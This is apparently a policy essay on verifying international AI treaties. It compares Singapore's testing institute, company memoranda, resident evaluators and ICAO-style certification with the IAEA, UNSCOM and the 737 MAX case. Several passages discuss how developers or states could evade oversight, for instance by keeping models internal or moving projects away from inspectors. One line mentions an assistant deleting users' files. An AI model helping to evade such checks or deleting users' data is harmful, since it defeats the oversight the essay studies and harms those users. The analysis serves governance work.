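Singapore has so far obtained access by agreement. IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 to develop ways to test models and exchange what they learn. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models through its cloud, though it is not a leading developer of such models itself. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes IMDA's view that earlier access would help "trusted partners" strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks. TechNode Global adds that the two sides planned a white paper as part of their work on how governments might structure access to frontier models.

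On 14 October Anthropic signed a memorandum with IMDA's parent ministry, MDDI, that provides for technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said the memorandum did not give Singapore priority access to models before their commercial release. He said the company would share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to Anthropic's judgment.

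*Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023, including on attacks against its models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the week of the signing, Anthropic and the institute held a session to train experts from government and civil society in evaluating models. This is a good way to spread scarce skills, but it also means that Anthropic is helping to train people who may one day evaluate its own models.

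A memorandum of this kind usually records intentions. The Australian Government (2026) published one in April, also with Anthropic, which by its own description states "shared understanding and intent". A company that loses interest can stop cooperating without breaking any law, and Britain has already had some experience of this. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might hold back new models.

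A legal power to request access doesn't guarantee access, and its usefulness depends on what happens after a refusal. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models, but Constantin reports that it has struggled to get access, including to Anthropic's Mythos.

The IAEA had the same problem with a far less cooperative party, North Korea. In February 1993 it asked for a special inspection of two sites that it suspected held undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The inspectors never got into the two sites, but because the agency had a right to ask, the refusal itself became grounds for a finding within weeks. Anthropic had no obligation to submit a model to the British, so nobody could draw the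 same conclusion when it declined.

### Hiring out the testing

A verifier could also use private testing firms, which Singapore has begun to certify. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the scheme, is an IMDA subsidiary that sets AI standards with the private sector, as Chee reports. Its leading members at launch included Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, which had a say in its direction. Their involvement is sensible for product testing, since they know where AI systems fail and will use tools they helped to shape. But if a treaty relied on the same arrangement, some of the companies being examined would have helped to set the standards used to examine them.

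The AI Verify Foundation began with five accredited firms: Resaro, Vulcan, PwC Singapore, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering. Each accreditation lasts one year, and AsiaOne quotes IMDA's chief executive as stressing that it recognises specific competences, not the ability to test every type of system. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five criteria: technical ability, good standing, sound finances, operational readiness, and a match between what the firm offers and what it can do. Good standing includes a commitment to do business in Singapore. Applicants pay no fee, so the foundation loses no income by rejecting one.

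The five criteria do not include independence from the client. The client chooses and pays the tester, so a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, which helps a young industry but would be odd for an inspectorate. In a treaty system, the verifier would have to assign and pay the tester.

The expiry date and the narrow scope would suit treaty verification well. A treaty body could list laboratories for particular jobs, such as testing models for hacking skills or knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and drop those that no longer met its standards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the chemical weapons ban, has designated laboratories in its member states this way for decades, including one at DSO National Laboratories in Singapore. To stay on the list, laboratories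 must do well in regular tests on samples whose contents they don't know. When inspectors send a real sample away for analysis, it goes to at least two laboratories, so that no single country's chemists can decide the result.

AI testers could face similar trials. Suppose the organisers give each tester a model with 20 planted faults and require it to find at least 18. A tester that finds each fault 95% of the time would pass about 92% of such trials, and one that finds each fault 70% of the time would pass about 4%. The trial would measure skill at finding faults that somebody already knows how to plant, and a real model may have other kinds. Even so, a suspicious government would learn more about a tester from the trial than from a review of the tester's finances and track record.

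### The state's stake in Anthropic

GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, owns about 1% of Anthropic after investing more than US$4.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). In August 2026, GIC joined the Australian asset manager Macquarie in a venture to build data centres for Anthropic. The Business Times' *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form venture for AI data centres* (2026) reports that the two investors will provide most of the equity for each project.

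Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The next day Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investments, wrote that the fund was one of the company's largest investors and would stay invested. Chong (2026), in *‘IPO and beyond’*, reports that GIC also uses its global network to support Anthropic's expansion.

The share offer valued Anthropic at about US$1.5 trillion, so a 1% stake would be worth roughly US$15 billion. If an unfavourable safety finding lowered the share price by 1%, GIC would lose about US$150 million on a stake that size, nearly four times the entire grant for the centre that houses Singapore's institute. There is no sign that the institute has ever softened a finding for this reason, but another government, or a rival company such as OpenAI, might have to take that on trust.

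GIC's *Institutional framework and governance structure* states that the Singapore government "neither directs nor interferes in GIC's investment decisions". Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore Govt Should Not Interfere in GIC Investments Says Minister* reports that Chee Hong Tat, the second minister for finance, made the same point in parliament. Neither statement was about Anthropic, and neither the government nor GIC appears to have published a reply on how GIC's stake in the company might affect AI testing.

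The general answer also assures investors only that ministers do not steer GIC, whereas a treaty partner would want to know whether GIC's holdings could sway ministers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, who called for a global AI auditor in October, is also the finance minister. GIC's *Lawrence Wong* lists him as the fund's deputy chairman and chairman of its Investment Strategies Committee. His predecessor chairs the board, according to GIC's *Lee Hsien Loong*. In the institute's favour, it is based at a university, several steps removed from both men, and outside estimates suggest that the stake is only about 2% of GIC's very large portfolio.

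How independent a testing institute needs to be depends on who has to believe its results. A bank reading a report on its chatbot probably only needs to know about GIC's stake in Anthropic. If Singapore regulated Anthropic, it would be reasonable to expect a written barrier between GIC and the testers, and to keep officials who sit on GIC's board out of decisions about the company. Treaty verification requires more independence, because if the institute cleared an Anthropic model, China would have to trust the government of a shareholder, and an internal barrier is unlikely to persuade it to do so.

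Selling the shares would not help much either. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information also has a memorandum with OpenAI, under which the company has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry, according to the ministry's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. Any country with the skills to test frontier models is likely to have similar ties. Many of the governments on the IAEA's Board likewise own or subsidise nuclear companies, but the agency is protected because no single government appoints the inspectors, sets the budget or decides the verdict. Singapore's investment is therefore a strong argument against its institute acting alone, but a weak one against Singaporeans serving in an international inspectorate.

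### Secrets and reports

An inspector has to learn secrets and keep them, but still be able to report violations. AI companies and their outside evaluators are already arguing about what evaluators may disclose. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. A Russian-language account of the same story, *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, adds that the companies were considering having their own staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for competing laboratories at the same time. It also reports that Anthropic said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators.

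The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who moves between rivals could carry a valuable training method from one to the other. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, even the news that an unreleased model is unusually good could be worth a lot of money. But researchers objected that the information a company regards as a trade secret often also shows a risk. A treaty verifier could not accept such terms. It has to work at every developer, so it cannot promise to avoid competitors, and a report that the tested party may veto is not evidence of compliance.

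A reasonable compromise would let the company check a draft for secrets but not change the finding. The parties could agree in advance on a short form in which the inspector states, for each clause, whether the evidence is consistent with the declaration. They could keep the supporting material under joint seal, and a small group from several states could open it if anyone disputed the finding.

In the nuclear system, inspectors report what they find but do not decide what it means. Under the IAEA's Statute, they report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the offending state to comply and reports the case to the agency's members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. A state can object to particular inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several, and the director general said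 they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for that country.

The political step can be slow and uneven. The director general reported Iran's undeclared nuclear work in November 2003, but the Board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005, by a vote of 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. In 2004 the Board expressed serious concern about undeclared experiments in South Korea but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated and the quantities of nuclear material were small, though critics thought its friends on the Board had also helped.

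The step is still worth keeping. An inspector can establish that the weights in a data centre do not match the declared fingerprint, but governments should decide whether that is a clerical error or grounds for sanctions, because they will bear the consequences. Inspectors who leave that judgement to others are also easier to readmit after a quarrel. For AI, the board would need to decide by majority, as the IAEA's does. If the United States and China each had a veto, the board could never find against either, but without vetoes they may refuse to join.

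A national institute has a simpler chain of command, but one less suited to treaty verification. Singapore's institute works under the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which answers to a minister. If a finding embarrassed an important investor or ally, the government could delay it or keep it private. A treaty that relied on such institutes should require them to send the full finding to every party at the same time, within a fixed number of days.

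### How UNSCOM lost its access

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows the risk of an inspectorate depending too heavily on a few governments. The Security Council created it in April 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent most of the inspectors and kept paying them. They also supplied intelligence, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for UNSCOM.

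At first the commission could hardly have worked without this help. But Iraq kept hiding documents and equipment, so in the mid-1990s UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment itself. It listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence. Some of the organisations that hid the weapons files also guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings that inspectors could use to learn where a convoy was going could also help a hostile government choose targets.

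In January 1999 *The New York Times* reported that, according to American officials, American spies had worked undercover in the inspection teams. In March *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the commission. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and these reports gave it evidence.

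UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and Iraq never let the commission back in. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return. Inspections resumed in November 2002, after a gap of almost four years.

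The spying was only partly to blame, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991 and cared more about getting the sanctions lifted than about ending the spying. But the revelations made UNSCOM very hard to defend, even for governments that wanted Iraq inspected. Refusing all intelligence would have been a mistake, because aerial and satellite photographs had led inspectors to Iraq's uranium equipment in 1991. Blix's rule that inspectors may accept intelligence leads but release only their formal report seems the right one for AI.

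Some testing institutes would find that rule hard to follow. When Britain renamed its institute from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, the government said it would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Such links make the institute better at testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon, but they would also give China a strong reason to keep the institute's staff out of a Chinese data centre. Beijing would probably be less suspicious of Singapore's institute because a university hosts it and it works on languages, although its friendly ties to American developers would be a drawback.

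### Evaluators inside the companies

Two proposed US laws would permanently place evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined one in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would place evaluators inside frontier developers, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. The other, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

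A resident evaluator would help most with internal deployment, which no customer or foreign tester can observe. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An outsider has almost no way to check such a rule, but a resident evaluator could see which model the engineers are using, read the logs before anyone has a reason to alter them, and ask a researcher why people have suddenly stopped discussing a project.

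A resident inspector is much more likely than a visiting one to be on site when a forbidden project leaves a visible sign. Suppose such signs appear on one working day in 50, at random. An inspector who visits for five days has about a 10% chance of being there on one of those days, while a resident who works 220 days a year has about a 99% chance. The real advantage would be smaller, because the company would learn the resident's habits and could move the project to another building.

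Resident inspectors may also grow too friendly with their hosts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, limits them to seven years at one site for this reason. AI evaluators may need a shorter limit, since the company hosting them could offer them several times their salary. Barring them from joining that company for a year or two afterwards would help, although it would also make recruitment harder.

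For a treaty, the main weakness of resident evaluators is who employs them. An American official inside an American company can tell the US government whether the company obeys American law, but China would have no reason to believe what that government passed on. China would want its own evaluators there, or at least neutral ones, and the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials work near its most valuable trade secrets. Both countries might accept resident evaluators from third countries who could report only in the short agreed form, though neither has suggested it.

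National resident inspectors would still make cheating harder. A government that wanted to hide a breach would have to silence or deceive its own inspectors and falsify their records, so more people could reveal the breach. The inspectors would also get developers used to on-site inspection before any foreign inspectors asked for access.

### One body or two?

Some people would expand the testing institutes' powers as treaties require, because the institutes already have staff, software and working relations with developers that a new organisation would need years to acquire. The IAEA is a useful precedent for combining roles. Under its Statute, it must promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy as well as guard against military use. It has helped countries develop nuclear medicine and power while inspecting them, so states that might have resented inspections got something in return. Many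 countries without frontier models would probably want the same bargain from an AI agency.

The main argument for separate testing and verification bodies is that companies would be less open with a verifier. The firms in Singapore's pilot, for example, would probably have said much less about their difficulties to a body that could report them for a breach. A body that promotes an industry can also be less strict when inspecting it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to a new agency. Congress did so largely because critics thought the commission went easy on the industry. IMDA similarly develops Singapore's digital economy and oversees the institute that tests AI.

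The IAEA's example only partly resolves this concern. The IAEA promotes nuclear energy to governments, but it does not depend on a few companies for access, training and investment. Separate departments handle its inspections and its technical assistance, and its inspectors had legal rights from the start. An AI testing institute that later took on treaty verification would begin with habits it had formed while relying on companies' voluntary cooperation.

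Expanding a national testing institute's role seems workable for domestic law. Parliament could give the institute the right to demand models, remove it from the control of the agency that courts investors, and fund it from a levy that no single company controls. More powers would not make it neutral enough to verify a treaty between rivals, because each institute belongs to one side or to an ally of one side. A separate international inspectorate should hold the right of access and write the report. National institutes should serve as its laboratories, with at least two of them examining each important model.

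That division has a drawback, because few people can test a frontier model well and both bodies would want to hire them. The inspectorate would probably have to borrow staff from the institutes at first, as UNSCOM borrowed staff from governments, but it should at least pay their salaries itself.

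## Treaties that rely on certification, as in civil aviation

An international inspectorate would be expensive and hard to negotiate, so governments might prefer a lighter treaty in which each party promises that its own regulator will test and certify every frontier model before release. Testing would then be the treaty obligation, so assurance testing and compliance verification might seem to be the same thing.

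Product assurance testing and treaty compliance verification remain different even when a treaty relies on certification. A buyer wants to know about one model, whereas a treaty partner wants to know whether the regulator tests every model properly and acts on bad results. Suppose companies in one country release ten models in a year, and the regulator certifies only nine of them after proper tests. All nine test reports are accurate, but the country has broken the treaty, and nobody could tell from the reports. Conversely, if the regulator tests a model competently and the model later causes harm, the country has still kept its promise.

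### How countries check one another's aviation safety

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation and its annexes, a manufacturer's home country certifies its aircraft designs, and an airline's home country certifies the airline. Other countries accept these certificates if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO does not certify aircraft or airlines itself, but since 1999 it has audited the governments that do. It stresses that these audits do not cover the airlines.

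The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, each question tests one of eight "critical elements" of a country's oversight, and the answer is either satisfactory or not. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that the country complies, they record a failure, so a country gains nothing by withholding documents. The score is

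satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A country that satisfies 483 of 700 applicable questions scores 69%, the world average that ICAO reported for 2025. Each question counts equally, so lacking a form lowers the score as much as lacking the power to ground an unsafe plane. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score from the questions that matter most for safety.

| Critical element | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
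|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Agencies with enough money and staff | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Fixing known safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Countries are much better at passing aviation laws than at fixing the problems their inspectors find. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn of a similar failure in AI, where an organisation may be certified without really following the required practices. They add that a certification programme may also miss its goal. It is hard to tell how far ICAO's audits have achieved their goal. Fatal accidents have become rarer since 1999 despite heavier traffic, but ICAO acknowledges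 that better technology and other safety measures contributed.

The audits are also slow. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* counts 15 safety audits that year, and at that rate auditing every member state would take almost 13 years. Countries learn the schedule months ahead, and ICAO (2025) complains that many make late requests to postpone. In its parallel programme of aviation security audits, states asked to postpone about 30% of the audits between 2022 and 2024. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can sometimes enter a building at two hours' notice. ICAO can tolerate the delays because a country's licensing system usually changes slowly, but a developer could train and release several generations of AI models between two audits.

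### What follows a serious finding

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". It means that a country is letting an airline, for example, operate below the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk. ICAO cannot ground the airline, but it sends the details to all its members, and each decides what to do.

In 2015, ICAO's auditors concluded that the Thai aviation department issued licences too leniently and had a conflict of interest, because it both regulated provincial airports and ran them. Bangkok Post's *ICAO red-flags Thailand's aviation safety standard* reports that ICAO gave the department 90 days to correct the problems and, when the department failed to do so, put a red flag beside Thailand's name on a public list. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then downgraded Thailand in its own ratings, which limited Thai airlines' flights to the United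 States. Thailand set up a separate regulator and brought in British advisers, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’* (2017).

The finding mattered because other countries could close their airports to Thai planes. The European Union uses the same power on a larger scale. Passport News reports that the EU bans all 126 airlines from 16 countries because their governments supervise them poorly.

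A country has less reason to respond to a significant safety concern if its airlines have little access left to lose. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. The European Union and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines after the invasion of Ukraine, so a safety concern could not reduce those airlines' access to the West much further.

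### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a similar system for AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, if their regulators met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Events since 2023 have weakened some of the proposal's premises.

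Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries will regulate their own developers, probably through licences and legal liability. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, but the United States still has no licensing law for frontier models, so an auditor would have no US licensing regulator to certify.

Countries also have to agree on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. They admit that some standards are hard to set without trade secrets. The right FLOP threshold, for instance, depends on how efficient the best training methods are, which companies and governments may not want to reveal. A government could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but other governments would have less reason to adopt it.

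The proposal covers only civilian AI, on the grounds that military agreements will take longer. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but this does little harm to passengers because airlines cannot use military aircraft to avoid the rules for airliners. With AI, an army and a bank can run the same model, and a government could exempt a project from the treaty by putting its defence ministry in charge. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it examined. Governments often do not publish their rules in these areas, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

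The proposal also assumes that an auditor can judge a regulator without entering the laboratories it supervises. This is the proposal's main attraction for the United States and China, since no foreign inspector would see their companies' methods. Countries that cannot afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms directly. International staff would therefore look most closely at countries with small AI industries, while countries with frontier models would supervise their own companies. The most important question is whether the regulator has seen every model, and in countries with frontier models the organisation would have to trust the regulator's answer.

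Finally, exclusion from trade has to be a serious penalty. Trager and colleagues want countries to write the trade restrictions into law as a condition of certification. The restrictions would then apply to violators by default, whereas under most treaties governments have to act to punish a violator. They concede that the arrangement could break down if a few large markets left.

A more practical problem is enforcing the import ban. A customs officer can't tell which AI model helped to design a washing machine, whereas an inspector can read a plane's registration on its fuselage when it lands. The threat to withhold chips is also weaker against China, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips there. If the United States lost its certificate, few governments could afford to shut out every product made with the help of American AI.

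Trager and Harack, who co-wrote the paper, address hidden activity in their 2025 report on verification, which accounts for small sites and secret uses. A certification system would need similar provisions before rivals could rely on it.

### Does AI resemble flying?

Josephine Teo compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026, five days after Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down. According to Lee, Teo thought that safeguards for advanced AI would need more research and testing, and that no country could make AI safe alone. Teo added that even the crew would refuse to board a plane if there were no safety rules.

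Certification works in aviation in large part because pilots share their passengers' fate, airlines that crash planes lose customers, and crashes are widely reported. ICAO can count these accidents. In 2025 there were 85 on 38 million commercial flights, including four fatal accidents that killed 387 people. If a government licenses unsafe airlines, their accidents will sooner or later show up in figures like these, whatever the government told the auditors.

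Teo's comparison fits publicly sold AI products well enough to be useful. Customers notice when an assistant deletes their files, and the company that sold it suffers. Some harms, such as an unfair loan decision, are harder to see, but outside testers can buy the product and look for them.

The comparison fails for a secret model. An airline needs customers who know it exists, but a state can gain a great deal from a hacking model it keeps secret. If the model works as intended, there is no accident comparable to a plane crash. The state has good reason to test the model for its own protection, but none to tell anyone about it. Under the deterrence condition described earlier, only the chance of detection and the penalty would then hold the state back, and auditing its civilian regulator would barely change either.

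### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification can also fail when the product is public and almost everyone wants it to be safe. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do checks on its behalf. At Boeing, about 45 FAA staff supervised roughly 1,500 such employees.

For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing let the software move part of the tail about four times as far as it had originally told the FAA, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. A 2020 investigation by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic.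 Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session but did not report it to the agency.

The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. False sensor readings triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's certificate, so its mistake spread to airlines around the world. But they corrected it faster than the FAA did. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, Singapore and the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. European and Chinese regulators then did their own reviews before letting the plane fly again. They could do this because the crashes were public and the planes were at their airports.

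ICAO's standards require a government to supervise anyone who does checks on its behalf, and ICAO holds that the government remains responsible. But an auditor who confirms that a country has a supervision procedure is unlikely to notice a dangerous change in one aircraft's software.

AI regulators will probably be even more tempted to delegate, because developers know their own models best and can pay specialists far more than a government can. Under a treaty, a rival would then be trusting a government that trusts a company to report on itself. At a minimum, the treaty body should repeat some of the tests. Suppose a regulator has certified 40 models, including four that it approved on the developer's word alone and that would have failed a proper test. If the treaty body retests ten of the 40 at random, it has a 70% chance of picking at least one of those four. Retesting 17 raises the chance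 to 90%. Retesting certified models would not catch a model that the developer never submitted.

### A voluntary test that came close to a licence

In the summer of 2026, the United States moved towards certifying frontier models, though it denied doing so. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

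The government had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House statement that overseeing AI models would be government overreach.

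Some lawyers doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted how much government machinery the order created for a framework that was voluntary in form. Mondaq's article said that a developer that declined to take part might face national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department did not contradict the letter of the June order, because the order's disclaimer covers only one section and the department relied on separate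 powers. But developers that saw Anthropic lose its best models for almost three weeks will think carefully before refusing a voluntary test.

This is domestic regulation, even if it becomes fully compulsory. The United States has not promised any other country that it will test these models, so it could raise the threshold or drop the scheme without breaking a treaty. Other governments know very little about how the scheme works. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). An auditor with a list like ICAO's would find agencies with real power and probably skilled testers, but no AI licensing law and no public standard.

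If the United States and China each ran such a scheme, they could both commit to testing every model above a common threshold. They would first have to agree on how much hacking ability is too much, and each would be reluctant to show the other how it measures this ability.

### Which agreements could rest on certification

Certification could be the main way to verify compliance with an agreement about products sold across borders, such as medical AI or customer service chatbots. Other countries could buy the product, repeat the tests and exclude it if the results didn't support the certificate. ASEAN, which Singapore will chair next year, would be a sensible place to try this. Its members trade heavily with one another, and none of them is home to a leading frontier developer with secrets to protect. A global auditor like the one Prime Minister Wong has proposed could start with the same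 products.

A duty to run an incident-reporting system would also suit audits like ICAO's. An auditor can check that the reporting office exists, has trained staff and has followed up the cases that became public. To verify a duty to report every serious incident, the auditor would also have to search for unreported ones.

If a treaty requires models to pass a dangerous-capability test before release, foreign testers could check released models against their certificates. But a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use would never have to apply for a certificate. To cover internal use as well, the parties would need chip records, resident evaluators or witnesses in addition to certification.

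A treaty could not rely on certification to verify limits on training runs or military AI, because the certificate would come from the government suspected of breaking them. A rival government would also have no product to buy and test.
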